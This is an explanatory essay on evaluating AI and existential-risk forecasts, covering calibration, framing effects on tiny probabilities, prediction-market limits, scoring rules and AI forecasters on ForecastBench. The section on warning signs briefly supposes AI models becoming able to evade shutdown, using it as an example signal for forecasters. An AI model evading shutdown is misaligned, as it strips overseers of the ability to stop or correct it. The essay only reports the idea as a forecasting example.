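Todd traces his own errors to two habits. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between the new trend and the old one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points. While a system is still failing most of a test, its score tends to grow exponentially, so a rise from 2% to 4% should suggest that 10% will become 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both habits, around the end of 2025.

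Forecasts can reveal overconfidence before any result is known. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports on readers' answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but most gave narrow ranges, so far apart that no possible result falls inside more than half of all the ranges. If the readers were calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain the result. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expect AGI soon and among people who think AI is a fad.

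### What gets scored, and who decides

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression to Todd's. The site tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

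Both verdicts can be correct. Extreme predictions get more attention, so a list of well-known ones will include many that went too far. Todd's list relies more on surveys, where cautious people outnumber bold ones. Selection also complicated the assessment of Metaculus's record. One analysis gave its community a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied that this score was based on a small subset of the questions, and that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines on the rest.

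The best-known failure on the Ledger's list is the 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, which kept radiologists busy. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and disliked talking to people. Hinton says about a hundred AI systems for reading scans have been approved, so his forecast was better about the technology than about how hospitals would respond. AI forecasts are often too high in this way, and a list made up of benchmarks would never show it.

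Writing checkable questions introduces its own bias. In August 2026, a writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten predictions for that year and found AI reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, with several systems getting perfect marks at the 2026 Olympiad. But the writer had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier to train an AI on. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which takes months of judgement and haggling.

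Loosely defined tasks are more like real work, but forecasts about them are harder to score. The writer asked two AI models whether an AI could yet organise a child's birthday party. One answer was that this had probably happened without anybody writing about it, and the other was that it probably hadn't happened. The writer settled on "unclear". The forecast had been 80%, so it scores 0.04 if the first answer is right and 0.64 if the second is.

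Even clear results may be weaker evidence than they seem. The superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the XPT multiply to about one in 32,000, and the experts' to about one in 500. If the four results had been independent, they would be evidence of about 65 to 1 that the experts understood AI better. But the same improvements in language models led to all four. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence is only about 3 to 1, because the experts' probability for each result was two to four times the superforecasters'.

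Most of the underestimates since 2022 could likewise come from the single mistake of expecting the slower trend of earlier years to return. A forecaster who avoided it would look highly skilled on dozens of questions, but would start getting them all wrong at once if progress slowed sharply in 2027.

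## How people and markets handle very small probabilities

Nearly all the AI forecasts whose outcomes are known so far were between 2% and 90%, so they can't show whether a forecaster who says "one in a million" really thinks an event is a thousand times less likely than one who says "one in a thousand" does. Researchers can study this without waiting for the event by asking the same people the same question in two ways.

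The Forecasting Research Institute used the survey website Prolific alongside the XPT to ask 912 college graduates about the risks in the tournament. The median respondent gave humanity a 5% chance of going extinct by 2100 from any cause, and a 2% chance of going extinct because of AI. Both figures lie between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this made him wonder at first what the tournament had added.

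The institute then surveyed these people again and showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | First answer | Second answer | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
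| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The same group of people estimated the chance of extinction at 2% and at one in 30 million. The first estimate comes to 160 million expected deaths and the second to 267.

AI's share of the total hardly changed, going from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. These shares are rough because they are ratios of medians, but respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no view of how big any of them are.

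Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number left on the list. Someone who answers that way would say 1 in 10 million if the list ended with the future president and 1 in 300,000 if it ended with lightning, even though their view of the risk was the same. Karger thought these people might be very badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer is closer to a verbal description than a numerical estimate, so it makes no sense to multiply it by eight billion.

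### Percentages, odds and examples

The second survey both replaced percentages with odds and added examples. To separate the two effects, the institute would need two more groups. One would see the rare examples but answer in percentages, and the other would answer in odds without rare examples. Readers suggested a very similar experiment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In their version, one group would read that lightning kills 0.0003% of people, and the other would see only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

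Readers disagreed about what the study would find. One expected the rare examples to have most of the effect. Another thought the odds would be enough, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 and mostly see odds for things like lotteries. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, although they are the same.

Research on how people read probabilities supports the second reader. Pighin (2023) cites an experiment in which more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a "3.7%" chance. In another, people were less willing to holiday in a country where 1 in 3,811 people had COVID-19 than in one where 26 in 100,000 did, though the rates are nearly the same. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* found that a medical condition seemed likelier and more alarming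 at 1 in 200 than when the same rate was written with larger numbers. If 1 in 100 feels bigger than 1%, people who feel that a chance is tiny will need a larger X to express it. But these experiments measured feelings and choices, so we can't use them to work out how much of a 600,000-fold drop the odds format explains.

Persoskie and Downs (2015) came closer in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, because they had people produce the numbers themselves. Some answered in the form "1 in X" and others in forms such as "X in 100,000". The format greatly affected the estimates, and in three studies its effect was just as large when people could see the probabilities of other risks. Seeing those probabilities also reduced the most extreme overestimates of rare dangers, but changed estimates of more common dangers less. So the "1 in X" format and the examples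 probably both lowered the extinction estimates.

Nobody has published the same test on superforecasters or AI experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by a factor of only 1,000, it would become one in 263,000.

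Superforecasters also seem to have had trouble with the bottom of the percentage scale. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, on each of four extinction questions, between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero. Some of them were probably rounding rather than claiming that no evidence could ever change their minds, which is what a probability of zero literally means. A forecaster has to care quite a lot about the difference to type 0.0001% instead of 0%.

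Rounding up distorts an average more than rounding down. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, a careless forecaster can be too low by at most one in a million, but too high by almost 100 percentage points. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect. A few answers that are far too high can distort the mean but hardly affect the median, which is a good reason to use the median here. However, the median will also be too high if more than half the group rounds up.

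Some forecasters may also have had a different event in mind. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. A commenter under Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suspected that many forecasters were picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people, 160 times the limit. The commenter suggested asking about several intermediate death tolls, so that forecasters would notice how far such losses are from extinction.

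### Wrong at a million to one

Answers to quiz questions can be checked, unlike answers to the extinction surveys, and they suggest that people who give extreme odds are often wrong. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, people chose the cause that killed more Americans and gave the odds that they were right.

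Participants' confidence roughly matched their accuracy up to odds of about 3 to 1. Above that, they gave higher odds without being much more accurate. The middle row of the table comes from a repeat of the experiment in which participants first heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability.

| Stated odds of being right | Wrong answers, if calibrated | Wrong answers in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
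| 1,000 to 1, after the lecture | 0.1% | About 17% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% or less | 10% to 15% |

To check whether people were just careless with large numbers, the psychologists invited 19 people to bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, on terms that would favour anyone whose odds were right. Thirteen accepted. About 12% of the answers rated that highly were wrong, and each of the 13 would have lost between $1 and $11 if the psychologists had collected the money.

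Not every one-in-a-million claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. Someone who guesses which of two causes of death is more common will be wrong half the time, but someone who predicts that no asteroid will destroy a city tomorrow will nearly always be right, even if they know nothing about asteroids. Some of the pairs were also misleading. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that about 30% of people gave odds above 50 to 1 that more Americans died from homicide than from suicide, when the reverse was true. Many people made this same error because murders get more news coverage.

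Between the first row and the last, the stated odds rose by a factor of at least 100, but the share of wrong answers fell only by about half. If AI forecasters use long odds in the same way, we can learn something from their choosing "one in a million" over "one in a hundred", but hardly anything from their choosing "one in a billion" over "one in a million".

Practice and feedback help. In the geopolitical tournaments of the 2010s, thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about 3% overall, but even they did worst on the forecasts they felt surest about.

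### Practising on lightning and bee stings

According to Morris, people make two opposite mistakes with rare events. They usually ignore an unlikely event altogether, but once somebody asks them about it, they think about how it could happen and give it too much weight. Any survey about a rare disaster has to ask about it, so the second mistake is hard to avoid.

Causes of death are useful for studying this because estimates can be checked against official statistics. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people learned that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor accidents, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They greatly overestimated deaths from botulism and tornadoes, and thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which killed 11 times as many. Another group learned instead that 1,000 Americans a year died by electrocution, and its estimates were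 lower by a factor of two to five. So one example can shift estimates even when people know something about the subject, though the shift here was far smaller than in the extinction survey.

Karger asked Rodriguez a question of this kind during their interview: what is the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting? Rodriguez guessed that it was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of being killed by lightning is about one in 300,000, she reasoned that allergic reactions to stings are probably more common than deadly lightning strikes and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000.

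In this case the example raised the estimate instead of lowering it, but the apparent improvement may come from confusion about the period. Karger had introduced the question by mentioning deaths in a specific year, while one in 50,000 is the risk over a whole lifetime. Spread over 80 years, that is about one in four million a year, so the first guess would have been right for a single year. With probabilities this small, misunderstanding the period can matter more than what the forecaster knows about the subject.

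Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, has led a larger experiment on how people forecast events with low and medium probabilities. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger warned that the pattern might not last and didn't say which methods were more accurate. The team also didn't know whether people forecast better when they think hard or when they answer with little thought. The full results do not seem to have been published since, so forecasters still have no tested method for estimating probabilities as small as one in a million.

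Research on ordinary probabilities offers some guidance. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) compared five ways of giving an estimate when the true probability was available, including rating scales, a line to mark and two kinds of number. The numbers generally did best. This favours asking for figures instead of phrases like "very unlikely", at least when people have had a chance to learn the true frequency.

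### Can the lessons carry over to AI?

Karger thinks they can, up to a point. Before looking it up, Rodriguez knew the chance of dying from a sting no better than the chance of extinction from AI. In both cases a forecaster has to turn a vague impression into a number, and a good format should help with that. Karger accepts that stings, unlike extinction from AI, have a base rate. He proposes working up to AI through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. The present rate is still useful for that question, but new technology might change it.

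This would teach researchers how to record someone's belief accurately, but it wouldn't show that the belief was well founded. Rodriguez could use the lightning example because she knew something about both lightning and wasps. To use it for AI, a forecaster would already need to know whether the probability of extinction is above or below one in 300,000, which is what is in dispute.

Morris also describes a plan to test well-paid top forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Forecasters would have no statistics to remember, so the task would be more like forecasting AI. But unlike people forecasting real events, they would know that somebody designed the world, and probably that the designer had a reason to include a rare disaster.

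The institute also wants to check whether forecasters contradict themselves, which it can do without knowing the true probabilities. A commenter under Morris's post gave the example of someone who puts the risk of extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%. These estimates attribute 80% of the risk to natural pandemics, and the survey could show the person this figure and ask whether they really believe it. The commenter also suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down.

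Both ideas are sensible, but consistency is a limited test. The 912 graduates would have passed this one in both surveys, because AI's share of the total was plausible each time, yet the answers differed by a factor of 600,000.

Some supporters of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved the danger, conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. The commenter objected that people are more likely to say 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% than the reverse. That may be true of the public when they answer in percentages, but it is much less obvious for people who volunteer odds of a million to one, who were far too confident in the 1977 experiments.

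### Why market prices don't settle it

Traders in a prediction market lose money if they are wrong, but that may not make prices accurate for very small probabilities. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens by the end of 2036 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 5 cents, people usually read the price as a 5% chance. Somebody who thinks the chance is one in a million should sell contracts until the price falls.

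However, the seller has to put up collateral so that the buyer is sure of getting paid. If the price is *p* dollars, the seller adds 1 − *p* of their own money and gets the whole dollar back in ten years if the event doesn't happen. Suppose that the collateral earns no interest and that a savings account would pay 4% a year. Even if the event is impossible, selling beats saving only when:

(1 − *p*) × 1.04¹⁰ < 1, so *p* > 1 − 1/1.48 = 0.324

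A trader who is certain the event won't happen therefore has no reason to sell below about 32 cents. Selling at 10 cents would earn only 1.1% a year. The table shows the break-even price for other deadlines and interest rates.

| Time until the deadline | Savings earn 2% a year | Savings earn 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 5 years | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| 10 years | 18.0% | 32.4% |

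The price doesn't have to be that high, because buyers also forgo interest on their money. Paying 32 cents makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is at least 48%, and without such buyers the price will be lower. But if a few of them push it up to 20 or 30 cents, sceptics have little reason to push it down. They could sell in the hope of buying back at a lower price next year, but then they are betting on other traders' opinions. The break-even price also falls as the deadline approaches, so traders may seem to be growing more sceptical when only time has passed.

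An exchange can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on collateral, as the American exchange Kalshi began to do in 2024. Prices would still be too coarse to represent very small probabilities. If a contract pays $1 and its price moves in steps of one cent, the lowest possible price corresponds to a probability of 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. With steps of a tenth of a cent, the lowest would be 0.1%, which is still 1,000 times one in a million.

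Finer steps wouldn't help much, because there is so little money to win. *Is there a nice way to bet on large-evidence, small-probability differences?* points out that bets normally work when people disagree by a lot, for instance when one says 10% and the other says 50%. If those two trade a $1 contract at 30 cents, each expects to gain 20 cents. If instead one says one in a million and the other says one in a billion, a contract that pays $1 million is worth $1 to the first person and a tenth of a cent to the second. Together they can expect to gain less than a dollar, which any fee could wipe out. To make this trade, the second person has to tie up almost $1 million for ten years and give up about $480,000 in interest.

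One answer to the puzzle is for the two people to bet on a related question on which they disagree by a moderate amount. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a question to settle the argument between its worried and sceptical camps, but had little success.

Gamblers also tend to pay too much for long shots. In *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) found that people who bet on American racehorses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of their money, compared with 23% for bets placed at random and 5.5% for bets on favourites. At 100 to 1, a 61% loss means that the horse wins about one race in 260, although the odds suggest one in 101. The track's cut explains part of the difference, but it applies to favourites as well. Racegoers misprice these horses even though they can watch thousands of races, and traders in a contract on an AI catastrophe would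 have no earlier cases to learn from.

A prediction market cannot measure the probability of human extinction, even if it charges no fees, pays full interest and attracts only perfectly rational traders. Nobody would be alive to collect the winnings, so a contract that pays out on extinction is worth nothing to a buyer, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion.

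## What scores can show about forecasts of one in a billion

Scoring a forecast requires only a stated probability and an outcome and, unlike betting, doesn't tie up anyone's money for ten years. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI disaster a one in 1,000 chance by the end of 2036, and another gives it one in a billion. Lower scores are better under both of the usual scoring rules.

| Outcome | Rule | One in 1,000 | One in a billion | Difference |
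|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | Brier | 0.000001 | Almost 0 | 0.000001 |
| No disaster | Log | 0.001 | Almost 0 | 0.001 |
| Disaster | Brier | 0.998 | Almost 1 | 0.002 |
| Disaster | Log | 6.9 | 20.7 | 13.8 |

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a one in a thousand chance of happening within the decade, and a second gives it one in a billion. If the disaster doesn't happen, the second forecaster scores better, but by too little to show in most rankings. If it does happen, their Brier scores are still nearly the same, and the second forecaster could make up the difference with about 2,000 questions of the same kind on which no disaster occurs. Under the log score, it would take about 13,800.

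The Brier score also penalizes a forecast of zero too lightly. On average, a forecast scores worse than the true probability would by the square of the difference between them. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the true chance is one in 1,000, a forecast of zero therefore does better on average than any forecast above one in 500. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that nobody should trust the rule to choose between two forecasts of a rare event. That is fair when both forecasts are wrong, but a correct forecast of one in 1,000 would still have the best expected score.

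*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Karger and colleagues wanted tournaments on existential risk to adopt it, because a forecaster who calls an event impossible and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score and can never recover. But one event can decide a whole contest. A forecaster who beats a rival by 0.01 on each of 1,000 ordinary questions gains a lead of 10, and a single disaster of the kind in the table would erase it.

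Some scholars want to penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Karger and colleagues would rather keep forecasts honest and let policymakers add caution afterwards. The log score already penalises underestimates more to some extent. Forecasting one in a billion when the true probability is one in 1,000 worsens the score by 0.013 on average, while the opposite mistake worsens it by 0.001. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

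### How many quiet results it takes

It takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*. Rare events need far more. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

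(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 quiet cases, the bound is one in 1,000. To bring it down to one in a billion takes three billion.

Fewer cases are enough to choose between one in a billion and a particular higher figure. Each quiet case is slightly more likely if the lower figure is right, and after *n* of them the evidence favours it by a factor of:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ÷ (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(*n* × (*p* − 10⁻⁹))

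This reaches 20 when *n* × (*p* − 10⁻⁹) is about 3.

| Higher figure | Quiet cases needed to favour one in a billion by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |
| One in 100 million | 330 million |

Even evidence of 20 to 1 may not change a sceptical reader's mind. Someone who starts out 100 to 1 in favour of one in 1,000 would still favour it by 5 to 1 after 3,000 cases without a disaster. A single disaster would multiply the odds in favour of one in 1,000 by a million. Outcomes can therefore discredit a forecast of one in a billion much faster than they can support it.

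Seismologists face this problem with much larger probabilities. They divide a region into thousands of cells and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of one in 1,000 and one in 3,000 per cell, using 10,000 cells and a judge who picks a winner only when the difference is too big to be chance. The judge chooses the higher forecast if there are more than 12 earthquakes and the lower one if there are fewer than two. If the higher forecast is right, there should be about ten earthquakes, and the chance of more than 12 is only 21%. If the lower forecast is right, the chance of fewer than two is 15%. So even with 10,000 results, the judge usually can't decide between two forecasts that differ by a factor of three.

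A badly chosen score can favor a wrong forecast over the right one. Seismologists had also ranked forecasts with a betting game in which forecasters divide a pot according to how much probability they gave to what happened. Serafini and colleagues tested a version that compares each forecast with a reference forecast, and set the reference five times too high. When the true probability was one in 1,000, the game had a 33% chance of choosing a forecast of one in 3,000 and less than a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the correct forecast.

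### Many questions, one future

LEAP asks at most six questions a month, or 720 in ten years. If each concerned a different very unlikely event, and none happened, the upper bound would be one in 240. The evidence would favour one in a billion over one in 1,000 by only 2 to 1.

One larger programme is ForecastBench, in which the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with human forecasters. Each round includes 500 questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 33 rounds between July 2024 and August 2026. At that rate, ForecastBench would include about 80,000 questions in ten years. If all of them were about very unlikely events, that would be enough for an upper bound of one in 27,000.

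These bounds assume independent questions, but questions about AI are correlated. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI progress over the next decade is fast enough to give each disaster on a long list a one in ten chance of happening, and a 99% chance that none of them can happen. Each disaster then has a one in 1,000 chance, but the chance of seeing no disasters at all is about 99%, whether the list has ten entries or 80,000. A decade with no disasters would therefore favour one in a billion over this scenario by a factor of only about 1.01, however many questions were asked about that decade, compared with about 20 for 3,000 independent questions.

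### Limits on extreme forecasts

Some forecasting sites and studies don't accept extreme probabilities. In Tetlock's long-range study, for example, forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. On a site with a minimum of 0.1%, someone who thinks the probability is one in a billion has to enter 0.1%, and gets the same score as someone who really thinks it is 0.1%, no matter how many results come in.

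Such limits keep one typing error from ruining a forecaster's record, because with a minimum of 0.1% the worst possible log score is 6.9 instead of infinity. They also make sense because the people who resolve questions make mistakes. If they wrongly record one event in 1,000 as having happened, a forecaster who wants a good log score should enter about 0.1% even for something impossible. For events less likely than that error rate, the forecast mostly reflects the chance of a mistake. Nobody would record human extinction by mistake, but people could easily disagree about whether AI had caused $100 billion of damage.

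Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for the death toll that has only a 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded, rather than for the chance that a disaster kills a million people. Forecasters then never have to choose a tiny probability, but their answers give no information about anything rarer than the smallest chance the organisers ask about.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

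In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, in central Italy. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official over the failure to warn the public. In 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. In the days before the earthquake, the estimated chance of a large earthquake nearby was about one in 1,000. If that estimate was right, a scientist who raised the alarm every time the risk reached that level would be wrong about 999 times out of 1,000.

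*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to illustrate a wider problem. People tend to look back at forecasts only after something extreme has happened, which rewards forecasters who always predict calamity. The paper compares three ways of forecasting 10,000 simulated outcomes that were mostly random. The table gives the average squared error of each, where lower is better.

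| Method | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the available information correctly | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Adds 2.5 to every correct forecast | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerated forecasts score by far the worst overall but the best in the extreme cases. The effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, so it should be strongest for events that are hard to predict, such as AI catastrophes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive this creates for forecasters, who lose nothing from a false alarm that nobody checks but make their reputation with a correct one.

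The simplest remedy is to score every forecast. It is also safe to select cases by their forecast, such as all those rated at 10%, but not by their outcome. Statisticians have designed proper scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes, and these restore the correct ranking of the three methods. But in most of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, these scores were no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecast was right. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some properties of extreme tails can't be scored properly.

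Scoring AI forecasts before all the questions have resolved can unintentionally bias the results. A question about whether something will happen by 2036 can resolve as "yes" in 2028, but usually can't resolve as "no" until 2036. A progress report in 2030 that scored only the resolved questions would therefore cover mostly events that happened, and would make forecasters who had given high probabilities look more accurate than they were.

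For human extinction, the bias is in the opposite direction. Nobody would be left to record the score if extinction happened, so forecasters can only be scored when it doesn't. A forecast of one in a billion then always scores better than one in 1,000, and zero scores better than both. The reason to use the log score here is its heavy penalty for overconfidence, but that penalty would never apply.

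### Warning signs and conditional forecasts

Tournaments can also include questions about events that would come before a disaster. A useful warning sign has to be reasonably likely and informative if it appears, but these qualities often conflict. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction but might have less than a one in 100,000 chance. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people might have a chance of 1% to 10%, but it would hardly change the risk.

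Ordinary scores can test forecasts of the more likely signs, but not estimates of how likely disaster is once a sign appears. A forecaster might give a sign a 10% chance and think that disaster would follow it one time in 100 million, which together make one in a billion. A hundred resolved questions could show that this person's 10% forecasts are reliable, but they couldn't test the one in 100 million. If the sign does appear, though, everyone can check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. This check would apply to the AI sceptics who said they would move from 0.1% to 1% if AI models could evade shutdown.

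Conditional forecasts state the link as a number. In one illustration by Karger and colleagues, world output has a 45% chance of growing by more than 15% in a year by 2045 if AI is good at programming by 2030, and a 10% chance if it isn't. They measure how useful such a condition is with an "evidence ratio":

evidence ratio = gap between the two average forecasts ÷ typical disagreement among forecasters

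If the forecasts in each branch have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the ratio is 35/10, or 3.5. If the condition were something like the Red Sox winning the World Series, the ratio would be about zero. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to build trees of such questions about AI risk.

The ratio is a sensible way to choose questions, but a high ratio shows only that forecasters agree that an event matters, and they might all be wrong. It also works badly for tiny probabilities because it uses the difference between forecasts. If a warning sign raised the risk of catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million, the risk would be a thousand times higher, but the difference would be only about 0.0001 percentage points. Comparing the logarithms of the forecasts would avoid this problem.

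Many conditional forecasts are never scored, because the condition doesn't happen. Those that are scored can be accurate and still mislead readers about the condition's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who thinks a mask mandate would save lives, but also that governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying. This forecaster could correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. A forecast of AI catastrophe "if governments agree to a pause" has the same problem, because governments are more likely to agree to a pause when AI already looks dangerous.

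### Testing the steps separately

A very small probability is much easier to test if it is the product of larger ones. If three safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 times, all three fail together once in a billion. About 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 rate, for a total of about 9,000 tests instead of three billion.

That saving disappears if the safeguards can fail together, like the reactor's backup generators in a flood. If one attack in 100,000 could defeat all three, the true risk would be at least one in 100,000, and 9,000 tests would have a 91% chance of missing it. Separate tests can support each probability in a chain, but not the assumption that the probabilities can be multiplied. Engineers can also attack software 3,000 times, but nobody can repeatedly test whether governments will hand control of their weapons to AI.

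Simulated worlds allow such repetition. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study AI forecasters. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how often each outcome follows. Three million replays would be a fair test of a forecast of one in a million, though they would test the forecaster's skill with tiny probabilities and not their knowledge of the real world.

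### Predicting other forecasters' answers

Intersubjective scoring doesn't need an outcome. In the version called reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, organisers divide good forecasters into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median. Forecasters can get their scores within days, even on questions about 2100.

The method has done well where researchers could check it. In the first of two studies in *Reciprocal Scoring*, forecasters randomly assigned to predict each other's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a third that had no incentive to be accurate. In the second, two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and largely agreed on which would work best.

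The method relies on everyone expecting the others to try hard. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all do serious research and say 500 million. But they could also all do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero, and no one would gain by being the only person to change. The solution is to include someone the others know is conscientious, so that they have to do serious research to match that person's answer.

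Special knowledge causes another difficulty. Someone who has read a decisive article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't find it. Large teams help, since if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help less when an engineer's reason for saying "one in a billion" takes years of training to understand.

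Karger and colleagues suggest basing prizes on the squared distance from the other team's median, which has the same weakness as the Brier score. If that median is one in a million, guesses of one in a billion and two in a million both have a squared distance of about one in a trillion. Measuring the distance in orders of magnitude would give forecasters a reason to distinguish between them. Even then, a perfect score would show only that the forecaster knows what other forecasters think. Karger and colleagues accept that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. Nobody knows how well the method works for events decades away.

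### Thousands of AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which helps with the problem of small samples but may not solve it. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them for the first time on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

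In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. On these questions, forecasters could see a market price from ten days before their answers were due, and one earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

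Dominus tested whether each forecaster had done better than the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions, so there is little evidence about whether they or the market forecast better.

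Contests with current human forecasts support the institute's conclusion better than ForecastBench does. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

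This matters very little for tiny probabilities, though. Dominus analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, but they covered only about 3,200 different questions. Even when 500 systems forecast the same event, it has only one outcome. ForecastBench also uses an index based on the Brier score. If a forecaster at the superforecasters' level changed every forecast of one in 1,000 to one in a billion, and none of the events happened, the index would rise by at most 0.0002 points. By comparison, Cassi led the superforecasters by one point in August.

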